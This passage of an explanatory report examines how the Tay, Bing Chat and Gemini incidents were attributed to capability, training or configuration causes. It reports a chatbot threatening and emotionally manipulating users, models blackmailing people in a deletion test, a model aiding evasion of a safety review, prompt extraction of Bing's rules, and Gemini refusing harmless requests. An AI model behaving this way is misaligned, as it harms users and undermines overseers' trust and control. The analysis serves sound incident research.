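# How public AI misbehavior incidents were explained: capability, training or configuration

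## The three kinds of cause and how they differ

The most widely used chatbots have publicly misbehaved several times. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Google's Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures of people a year later, and in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. After such an incident, the developer, outside researchers and reporters each offer an attribution, a claim about what caused it.

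Explanations of these incidents mostly cite one of three kinds of cause. A capability limit means the model could not do better, because it lost track of the conversation, misread the request or did not know something. A training cause is a fault in what the model learned from its training text or from the scores its answers received. A configuration cause lies in what surrounds the finished model, such as its standing instructions, the documents it can look up or the software that runs it.

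The kind of cause affects how a developer can fix the problem. A developer can delete a bad instruction in minutes without changing the model. Undoing bad training requires retraining the model or restoring the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. If the problem is a capability limit, the developer may have few options besides waiting for a better model or not using the current one for that task.

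### How a chatbot is made and run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, distinguishes a model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and the training program corrects the weights whenever the model predicts the next word badly. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that continues "to be or not to" with "the". The correction makes "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. After weeks or months of this on tens of thousands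 of chips or more, the model can continue almost any text but has little tendency to refuse a harmful request.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of good answers written by people and existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI uses many reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and has to decide how much each one counts. Nobody types rules into the weights, so when training causes misbehavior, there is seldom a line that an engineer can find and delete.

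After post-training, the weights stay fixed until the next update. Each time a user writes, the software assembles one long text for the model to continue. It opens with the system prompt, instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see. The conversation so far follows, along with anything that retrieval has fetched, such as web pages or a shop's order records. Many chatbots also have tools. The model writes a request to search, calculate or run code, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the trained model for its users. It includes the step that picks each next word from the likely ones, and changing a setting in that step can make the same weights produce more repetitive or more erratic prose.

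The same weights can run under several configurations at once. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it do not reach customers who connect their own software to Claude directly. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which some chats without web search use. So someone who sees Claude misbehave in the app often cannot know which instructions it was running under.

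### What each cause predicts

Investigators cannot tell what caused a bad answer from the answer alone. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that an action that looks malicious can come from confusion. A quick way to look for the cause is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers to keep these texts for investigators, but warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. A counterfactual test gives firmer evidence. The investigator changes one suspected cause, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the behavior changes.

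In a hypothetical case, a shoe shop runs its help desk on a model rented from an AI company. On Tuesday a customer pastes in a long quarrel with a courier and asks for a refund, and the model calls him an idiot who cannot read a returns policy. The shop's records show that on Monday someone added "Be blunt and funny" to the system prompt. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, an engineer replays the conversation a hundred times and counts forty insults.

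The new line is an obvious possible cause. But the model may also have learned to be rude in training, for example from a reward signal that favored witty put-downs. Or it may have lost track of who wrote what in the pasted quarrel and answered the customer in the courier's words. These three explanations predict different results.

| If the insults come from | Monday's line removed, same weights | Same weights in a travel agency's chatbot | Plain order to stay polite, plus brief training that rewards politeness |
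|---|---|---|---|
| the new line (configuration) | They stop | None appear | They stop |
| learned bad manners (training) | They continue | Annoyed customers get them too | They become rare |
| confusion over who wrote what (capability) | They continue | They appear when someone pastes in a quarrel | They continue |

Removing a suspect line from the configuration shows whether that line caused the misbehavior. It cannot distinguish bad training from a capability limit, because both are in the model's weights. To tell them apart, an engineer has to try to get better behavior from the same model.

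*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early program-writing model, defines capability and misalignment fairly exactly. It counts a model as capable of a task if, for example, careful prompting or further training on far less data than pretraining used can get the model to do it. Misalignment broadly means a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions when it could have acted as intended. Under the paper's definition, which builds on capability, a model is misaligned if it gives users something other than what they want, even though it is capable both of giving the better answer and of telling which answer they want.

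The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Lack of skill cannot easily explain this, since the same model did better on the same problems after correct examples. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that unfamiliar input may disrupt a model so badly that it cannot write good code afterwards. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code in Codex's training data is full of such bugs.

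The Codex result also shows why the shoe shop's test needs the rewards as well as an instruction. Explicitly telling the model to write correct code, even if the earlier code had bugs, helped only a little. A model can therefore fail to follow an instruction it is capable of following, and an investigator who tries only an instruction will sometimes report a capability limit that does not exist.

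Even then, capability and training causes are not perfectly separate. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper for social scientists who use language models, divides failures in a similar way: the task exceeds the model's capacity, post-training interferes with a capacity the model has, or the prompt fails to bring that capacity out. Its example of missing capacity is translation into a language that hardly occurs in the training data. More text in that language would fix the problem, so this limit also comes from training. It counts as a capability limit because the model in its current form cannot do the task.

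Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated tests like these in *Would this change your answer?*. In their pipeline, one model flags odd behavior in another, edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior recurs. Gemma, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the pipeline renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. By the Codex standard, Gemma was capable of the arithmetic, and the misleading names triggered the error. In another case, the pipeline traced a model's help with dodging a safety review to a single line in the system prompt, which told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A third behavior, swapping a user's data for a sine wave in MATLAB code, also appeared under other MATLAB prompts, as would be expected if training were the cause. But prompt edits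 cannot show which training data produced the habit, a question the paper expressly leaves aside.

Tests of a suspected cause often explain only part of the behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, collects ten cases in which a closer look gave alarming behavior a more innocent explanation. In one of them, Hopman and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models that faced deletion blackmailed people. When they removed a prompt instruction to consider how the situation affected the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction accounted for most of the blackmail, but the remaining rate is still high and unexplained.

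The clearest test for a configuration cause is to run the model's weights on their own. CSET reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticize China's ruling party in its official app, but that the refusals disappeared when users downloaded the weights and ran them independently. CSET gives no figures for this. If the weights still refused on some topics when run alone, training would have to be part of the cause.

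Restoring an old setting tests whether the new one mattered. If a new instruction stops the behavior, however, that doesn't show that configuration was the cause, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap against flattery, then replaced the model.

### What changed and what made it possible

Engineers who run large computer services have long distinguished what triggers a failure from what makes it possible. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a sample incident report about an imaginary outage, has separate entries for the two. In the example, a search engine for Shakespeare's works leaks a little computing capacity whenever someone searches for a word that Shakespeare never used. Few people do, so nobody notices the leak. Then a newly found sonnet contains such a word, traffic rises 88-fold,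 and the service is down for 66 minutes. The report lists the surge as the trigger and explains under root causes how the surge and the old leak combined.

In real outages, the common triggers differ from the common root causes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37 percent of them, configuration changes 31 percent and changes in user behavior 9 percent. The most common root cause was software faults, at 41 percent, followed by failures in the development process, at 20 percent. Configuration was not among the top five root causes. These were ordinary computer services, and the trigger and root-cause categories do not match exactly, but a configuration change often seems to expose a weakness elsewhere.

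For chatbots, it helps to use "trigger" more narrowly than Google does, to mean the user's input or the situation that set off the behavior, as distinct from what made the model prone to it. In the shoe shop example, the trigger is the customer's message with the pasted quarrel. The line the shop added on Monday is also a change, but it counts as configuration because the shop made it and can reverse it.

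Suppose the engineer removes Monday's line and the insults stop. She then puts the line back, swaps in a rival company's model, and gets a hundred brisk but civil answers. The insults needed both the line and this particular model. The AI company would be right that the shop's prompt caused the incident, and the shop would be right that a better-trained model would have taken "blunt" to mean "short". Adding the line set off the insults that day, but the model's training explains why the line had that effect, and another business that writes a similar line will get the same insults. If the AI company reports only the prompt's role, its account is true, but the weakness in the model remains.

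Ezell and colleagues base their scheme for investigating incidents on such chains. Factors in the system make it prone to fail, factors in the context trigger the failure, and the last step is an error of observation, understanding, decision or execution. In their scheme, "the model misread the request" describes the last step, and an investigator should then ask why it misread. Unlike this report, they group training data and the system prompt together, because both stay the same from one use to the next. They concede that categories can blur and advise choosing the one that best points to a remedy.

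AI incidents usually seem to have several causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, analyzed 41 cases from a public database of AI failures and assigned each an average of 3.78 technical failure causes. They marked slightly over half of all the labels in their scheme as only "potential", so the average includes possible causes as well as established ones. They had to infer most of this from public reports, because outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

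When behavior shifts after an update, the natural method is to compare the model before and after, as *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (2026) argues. Studying the new model alone cannot show what changed. But a comparison will miss a weakness that both versions share and that only a new prompt or a new kind of user brings out.

Microsoft's explanation of Tay's behavior is an early example of emphasizing the trigger. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on March 23, 2016, to imitate a 19-year-old American and learn from the people who wrote to it. Users fed it racist and sexist phrases, and Tay soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had by then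 held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, so the users probably did make a difference.

The attack explains why Tay failed that day, but not why it was so easy to manipulate. Peter Lee of Microsoft took responsibility for the company's failure to foresee the abuse but did not say how the attack worked, PCWorld reported. Tay posted many of its worst tweets after users told it to "repeat after me", but it also said the Holocaust was made up when a user simply asked whether it had happened. Microsoft did not disclose whether the repeating was a built-in function, which would be a configuration cause, or something Tay had learned.

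## Bing Chat's hostile conversations, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, which ran on a model from OpenAI. The chatbot searched the web to answer users' questions and cited its sources. ChatGPT was then ten weeks old, and Microsoft was racing Google to bring the same technology to search. Microsoft admitted testers from a waiting list, and within days some of them were posting screenshots in which the chatbot insulted, threatened or pleaded with them.

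### From the launch to the five-turn limit

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, told the chatbot he was an OpenAI developer and asked it to print its instructions. It produced a long list of rules for a chatbot code-named Sydney, and he tweeted about them. He later gave the chatbot his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for him, found his tweets and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules mattered more, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted this exchange and several others in a blog post, *Bing* (2023).

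Another quarrel began when a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film would come out in December 2022, but correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. It eventually told the user to apologize, drop the subject or come back with a better attitude. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* describes how Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, tried the same thing with a Black Panther film from November 2022. The chatbot told him that the film was not out yet and that the date was February 14, 2022.

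The most famous conversation took place on that same February 14, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for two hours. He published the full transcript with *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own as freely as possible. It wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he kept asking about its darkest wishes, it called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to leave it alone. About an hour in, it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It spent much of the next hour trying to get him to say he loved it too, and when he mentioned his wife, it told him that he was not happily married.

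Willison noted in an update that by February 17 Microsoft had limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day. The chatbot had also begun declining to continue when users asked about Bing's AI.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft explained the chatbot's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published a little over a week after the launch. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft believed that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of users' messages. The company added that this copying took a lot of prompting, so most users would never see it.

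Losing track of the question is a capability limit. Microsoft's remark about tone describes a trigger, the way the user writes, but does not explain why the model follows it. Chatbots that stay polite with rude customers generally learn to do so in post-training, so the remark points toward a training cause that Microsoft did not discuss.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was less definite when Roose interviewed him on February 15. Scott said he did not know why the chatbot had told Roose it loved him, but thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

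Roose's transcript gives little support to the idea that the model was confused. He sent 61 messages, and even late in the conversation the replies respond to what he had just written, which a model that had lost track would not have done. When he mentions a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, the chatbot calls the dinner boring. When he asks for help buying a rake, it gives ordinary shopping advice, and two messages later it says again that it wants his love. The model also seems to have been capable of answering politely by the standard of OpenAI's Codex paper, since it did so when asked about the rake.

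The Avatar quarrel included a capability failure. According to the leaked rules, the model's knowledge stopped sometime in 2021, so December 2022 was still in the future in the text it had learned from. It had the correct current date but could not work out that December 2022 had passed. This explains the mistake about the film but not the demand for an apology, because a model can be wrong about the year and still be polite.

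The users' tone explains some of what happened. Roose asked the chatbot for dark wishes and it supplied them, and shortly before it declared its love, he had written that he trusted and liked it. But its first hostile outburst answered a gently worded request to continue, "as a friend". The Avatar user was also fairly mild, and at one point told the chatbot that their intentions had been good throughout. If the model had just copied the users' tone, both conversations would have stayed civil.

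The chatbot could turn hostile in fewer than 15 questions, Microsoft's threshold. It threatened von Hagen in answer to a single question. In the Avatar quarrel, it accused the user of wasting its time after about eight messages, though Willison printed only highlights and the true number may be higher. Roose's conversation does fit the threshold. The chatbot expressed a wish to be alive in reply to his 16th message, first became hostile in reply to his 27th and declared its love in reply to his 44th.

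These cases show that hostile replies did not require a long conversation, but they cannot show how much length mattered, because testers posted their strangest conversations rather than their ordinary ones. Microsoft could have compared short and long sessions in its logs. In its post, it reported that 71 percent of ratings for the AI's answers were positive, but gave no rate of hostile replies for sessions of any length.

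### The leaked rules

Willison thought the rules von Hagen had obtained might be the cause. They were so detailed that Willison suspected Microsoft of using them in place of the training that had made ChatGPT polite. Willison also suggested, half in jest, that everything might be explained by one line saying that replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If a badly written system prompt was the problem, the cause was configuration.

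The rules clearly shaped what the chatbot wrote. They include the phrase "confidential and permanent" to describe the rules, and the reply to von Hagen repeats it. The reply also lists the safety rules, even a ban on creative writing about influential politicians, which had nothing to do with the question. But none of the leaked rules calls for threats or insults. They tell the chatbot to decline when a user asks to see or change the rules, so something other than their wording must have turned a refusal into a threat.

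It is also uncertain how closely the leaked text matched the real system prompt. Several people extracted nearly the same text by different methods, which would be unlikely if the model had made it up each time. In the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person who had extracted the rules many times reported that they changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a real prompt would. A Microsoft manager, however, had publicly denied that this was the real prompt. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, at first called the leaks fake, partly because they described commands for deleting knowledge from the model, which no such system had. Branwen later concluded that the leaks were a mixture of real and invented text, with parts missing.

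On February 17 Willison suggested almost the opposite, that the hostile replies might come from a model that no longer had its rules. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long conversation the rules at the beginning may be cut from its input. Roose's transcript is evidence against this. In the reply that declares its love, the chatbot also writes that it is not a system that provides "informative, visual, logical and actionable responses". Those four adjectives appear in the same order in the leaked rules, and had not appeared earlier in the conversation. So either the rules were still in the model's input after an hour, or the model had learned them in training.

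Only Microsoft and OpenAI could have tested how much the prompt contributed, by giving the same rules to a different model or different rules to this one.

### Too little post-training, or the wrong kind

Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, blamed training. Hubinger collected screenshots in a post and was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the training that adapts a pretrained model to its job. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anyone. Microsoft described the new model as more powerful than ChatGPT, and Hubinger raised the more worrying possibility that such behavior may be harder to train out of larger models.

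In the comments, Branwen proposed a more specific theory, guessing that Bing's chatbot was an early version of GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's model, and that Microsoft had quickly trained it to imitate sample dialogues, with little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, rewarding the model based on which answers people preferred.

Branwen's theory would explain why long conversations went worse. A model that has only imitated good dialogues has had little practice recovering from a bad one. Once it writes something odd, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, so the next reply is likely to be odder. Branwen argues that RLHF teaches a model to return to its usual manner. If Branwen is right, longer conversations did make Bing's behavior worse, as Microsoft said, but not for the reason Microsoft gave.

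Branwen had several pieces of evidence, of uneven strength.

- **The schedule.** Microsoft launched its chatbot less than two and a half months after ChatGPT came out, which is very little time to collect ratings and build an RLHF system. Branwen conceded that the real figure could be closer to six months, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described seeing the model in the summer of 2022.
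- **Repetition.** Models without RLHF tend to get stuck in loops, which human raters dislike and RLHF therefore suppresses. The pattern is easy to find in Roose's transcript, where the line "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" occurs in 16 of the last 21 replies.
- **Microsoft's own description.** At the launch event Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, explained how her team had made the chatbot safe. They generated harmful conversations with a simulator, trained filters to recognize them and fine-tuned the model. Bird did not mention RLHF. That is weak evidence, because a launch presentation leaves out a great deal.

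Roose saw one of those filters operate. Twice the chatbot began listing destructive acts, and each time a stock message replaced the text. The same thing happened when he asked how it would hack into computer systems. The filter did not remove the chatbot's declarations of love. Branwen suggested, plausibly, that a filter can catch only the kinds of harm its builders thought of, and that probably no one at Microsoft had planned for a search engine trying to break up a marriage.

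When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version of it. Branwen then added a note to the comment saying that the theory had been confirmed. However, Microsoft had confirmed only which model the chatbot used, and had not said whether that model had gone through RLHF.

On March 1, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, attributed a change in the chatbot's behavior to "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that the earlier version had been fine-tuned without RLHF, but the phrase could just as well mean that the two versions had different kinds of RLHF.

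Later still, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing the model out without more training, because it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship. If it is accurate, OpenAI expected roughly this kind of trouble and considered more training the remedy. That supports the view that the model's post-training was inadequate, but "more training" need not mean RLHF, as Branwen assumed it did.

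Inadequate post-training has the best support of the explanations people proposed at the time. It can explain the threat that came after a single question, the repetition and the contrast with ChatGPT, none of which Microsoft's account explains well. But all the evidence is indirect, and Branwen had not used the chatbot.

### A familiar kind of story

Other writers suggested that the behavior came from pretraining. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, guessed in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought this more likely than that it had developed goals of its own. He too was working from tweets and articles, without access to the chatbot. Roose also wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces someone, or whether his questions about dark fantasies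 had made an unhinged reply more likely.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and the training data contains many stories in which a machine resents its makers, wants to be human or falls in love. A journalist's question to a chatbot about its hidden desires resembles the opening of such a story. Von Hagen's question, which set the chatbot's rules against a person's safety, resembles the conflicts in Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

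Imitation of stories about rebellious machines explains the Avatar quarrel less well, because that conversation began with cinema listings. The quarrel does resemble an ordinary internet argument in which neither side will admit a mistake, and Branwen suspected that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on old chatbot conversations full of bickering, flirting and emoji. But if the explanation covers imitation of any human writing, it risks accounting for anything a chatbot writes, since somebody has probably written something similar before.

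The story-continuation explanation is also compatible with the theory of missing post-training. The model would have learned the hostile or lovesick character in pretraining, and post-training would have failed to keep the model from playing it. ChatGPT's model was presumably trained on much of the same science fiction, so the stories alone cannot explain why Bing's chatbot behaved so much worse.

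Which of the two accounts is right does affect how alarming the threats were. One commenter on Hubinger's post objected to calling the chatbot misaligned, because a model that writes about harming someone need not be planning any harm. The commenter considered most of the examples theatrical. Hubinger replied that "misaligned" here meant only that the model did not do what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. In that sense the label fits whether or not the chatbot was playing a part. Another commenter added that the difference would shrink once a model could act, since a system that carries out a villain's plan does damage even if it is role-playing.

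### The complaint of November 2022

A few days after the limits came in, people found that the behavior began before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and rejected all feedback. A support agent on the forum did not understand the complaint.

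The same thread contains a quarrel from December 5 that closely resembles the one about Avatar. Al-Sibai recounts in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the chatbot maintained Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, it accused the user of spreading disinformation. In both quarrels, a user corrected the model's outdated information and the model attacked the user. Al-Sibai could not verify the transcripts, but the users posted them two months before there was a famous example to imitate.

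The date, November 2022, rules out the explanation that Bing was retrieving coverage of its own misconduct, because there was no such coverage yet. By February, some of its replies did draw on news and tweets about its misconduct that it found by searching the web. Branwen described a possible feedback loop in which the more people wrote about a menacing Sydney, the more such text the chatbot would retrieve when someone asked about Sydney. Such retrieval may well have affected von Hagen's conversation.

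The complaint is more ambiguous as evidence about Microsoft's explanation. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that the complainant had become increasingly aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. A model that takes on the user's tone would also have responded aggressively.

The complaint would be stronger evidence about the cause if it were clear which model was running. A Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis that the tests in India had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". Parakhin, in tweets that Branwen collected, described a gradual development from Turing-Megatron, an older Microsoft model, to the best model OpenAI had produced. Neither said when the switch happened. If the November chatbot still ran on Microsoft's older model, two different models had behaved in the same way, and the cause probably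 lay in something they shared, such as the rules or the sample dialogues. If it already ran on an early GPT-4, the complaint shows only that the fault existed before the launch.

In either case, Microsoft could have known about the problem. Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, set the forum posts beside Microsoft's published principles on responsible AI and left readers to draw their own conclusions. He had no evidence that anyone in charge had read the complaint before February, and the support agent's confusion suggests that it never reached the engineers.

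### Why the five-turn limit settled nothing

Fewer alarming screenshots appeared after Microsoft limited conversations to five turns on February 17, but this is weak evidence for its view that long sessions were to blame, because nearly every other explanation predicts the same result. If the model drifted because it had not learned to recover from a bad reply, five turns gave it little room to drift. If it was continuing a story, users had less time to set one up. If the rules dropped out of the model's view in long conversations, they now stayed in view. Branwen called the limit a crude hack that would hide the drift without fixing it.

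Microsoft also introduced a five-exchange limit and a refusal to discuss Bing's AI at the same time, so an outsider who saw fewer threats after February 17 could not tell which change had worked. The limit would not have prevented von Hagen's threat, which took one exchange. The refusal might have, and it would also have cut short Roose's questions about the chatbot's name and rules.

A better test would have kept sessions short, allowed every topic and counted the hostile replies. If there were still many, long sessions could not be the main cause. Microsoft published no such count. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023) described a new case of rudeness that May.

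The following February, Fortune (2024) reported on a user who had asked Copilot, as the chatbot was by then called, to avoid emoji because they caused extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologized, used three more and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Microsoft had updated its models by then, so the case is weak evidence about the original model. The behavior may even have had a new cause. In 2023 Branwen had predicted that later models would learn the Sydney character from articles and screenshots about it in their training data.

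### What only Microsoft and OpenAI could check

Neither company released the model's weights, so outsiders could not run the early GPT-4 without Microsoft's rules to see whether the rules mattered. They also could not compare it with the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 to see what additional training had changed. Tests of the live chatbot soon became unreliable too. After one user gave it a link to Willison's article about its behavior, it replied that Willison had made up the conversation for entertainment. By then it was also retrieving LessWrong comments about how it had been trained, and Branwen warned readers not to trust any answers it gave on the subject after February 16.

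The public record still does not include the full system prompt, what post-training the model had received by February 7, which model was running in India in November 2022, or what share of short sessions turned hostile.

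## Gemini's inaccurate images of people, February 2024

A year after Bing's hostile conversations, Google had an incident in which outsiders could work out more of the cause. Early in February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its chatbot Gemini. By February 22 it had paused images of people because many were historically inaccurate and Gemini refused some harmless requests.

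### False history and refused requests

One early complaint dates from February 9, according to Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024), which collected users' screenshots. A Reddit user asked for a photo of a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got an image of a woman who the user thought looked Indian with dyed hair. When the user objected, Gemini replied that it could not generate images of that. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, drew a white woman for the same request.

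Similar screenshots spread on X from February 19. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a request for a Founding Father of America that produced images of a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. A request for a pope produced images of an Indian woman and a Black man. The most notorious images, from requests for a German soldier in 1943, showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms.

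Gemini's other failure was refusing some requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Gemini accepted requests for a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but refused an otherwise identical request for a white couple.

It is unclear how common either failure was. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple, among others, and it drew white people. *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* includes Gemini images of the Founding Fathers from February 21, almost all of them showing white men in wigs. Google was by then promising immediate improvements, so some of these results may come from a partly repaired system. As with Bing, people mostly shared the worst examples.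 But the requests behind those examples were short and ordinary, and several users got the same kind of result, so the failures cannot have been very rare.

### Google's explanation

Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, acknowledged the historical errors on February 21. He wrote that Google designed its image tools to reflect its users around the world, that historical subjects had "more nuance to them", and that Google would "further tune" for this. Two days later Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

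Raghavan began by explaining that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent pictures and pictures of real people. Google also wanted it to show a range of people when a request was open-ended, such as one for football players. But a request for people in a historical setting, or for a particular kind of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", was supposed to produce an accurate picture. By this standard the refusal to draw a white couple was a malfunction, and Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

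His first explanation was that the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". This fits the soldiers and the popes. It also fits the Scandinavian woman, if the tuning applied even when the user had described the person's looks.

However, "tuning" could mean fine-tuning a model, editing a system's instructions or adjusting a filter, so the word does not establish where the rule was. If Google had trained the preference for variety into Imagen 2, the image model that Gemini used, any other product built on Imagen 2 would have drawn the same soldiers. An instruction inside the Gemini app would not have affected those products. Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google's underlying models, which hints that the preference was in the app, but he did not say so directly.

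Raghavan's second explanation was that "over time, the model became way more cautious than we intended" and wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive. He did not explain what had made it more cautious. If the change happened during Gemini's three weeks in public, someone must have updated the model or changed the system around it. He may instead have meant that caution built up before the launch, as Google added rounds of safety training or more rules. The refusal that the Reddit user received on February 9 shows that Gemini was declining some harmless requests about a week after the launch.

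General caution also does not explain why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple but not a white one. A filter might have treated "white" as a sign of racist content, for example, but Google released nothing that would confirm or rule this out. The post has no figures, either for how many requests went wrong or for what happened when engineers changed the tuning.

Raghavan ended by noting that all language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up. Hallucination would be a capability limit, but it explains these pictures poorly. If Gemini had lacked information about what German soldiers looked like, it would have got the uniforms wrong too, and its mistakes about race would not have been so consistently in one direction.

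### How one model rewrites a request for another

Imagen 2, not Gemini's language model, drew the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compares the language model to a manager who takes a request, adds an interpretation and passes the result to Imagen 2. Historical errors can arise in a system of this kind.

1. A user types "Draw a German soldier in 1943."
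2. The language model recognizes a request for a picture and starts writing a description for the image model.
3. A standing instruction tells it to vary the ethnicity and gender of the people it describes. It writes "a Black German soldier in a 1943 uniform" and "an Asian woman in a 1943 German uniform".
4. The image model draws what the descriptions ask for. It never receives the user's own words, so it cannot notice that the user did not mention race.
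5. The language model shows the user the pictures with a short caption.

Each model could be working as designed here. The image model has correctly drawn what its text prompt describes, and the language model has followed an instruction that lacks an exception for history. The language model very likely also encodes the fact that German soldiers in 1943 were overwhelmingly white men, but nothing in the instruction requires it to use that fact.

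Developers adopted the method to counter an older bias in image models. These models learn from captioned pictures, mostly from American and European websites, and tend to draw what those pictures most often show for a given word. The Washington Post found that Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, showed only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white. Early users of DALL-E 2 complained that it usually drew chief executives as white men.

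OpenAI responded in July 2022 with a change described in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. When a request such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender, the system adjusted it to produce a wider range of people. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Adjusting requests takes much less work than filtering billions of training pictures or retraining the model. The same condition in Gemini would have left the request for a Scandinavian woman unchanged, but not the one for a German soldier, which mentions neither race nor gender.

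### Evidence that Gemini rewrote requests

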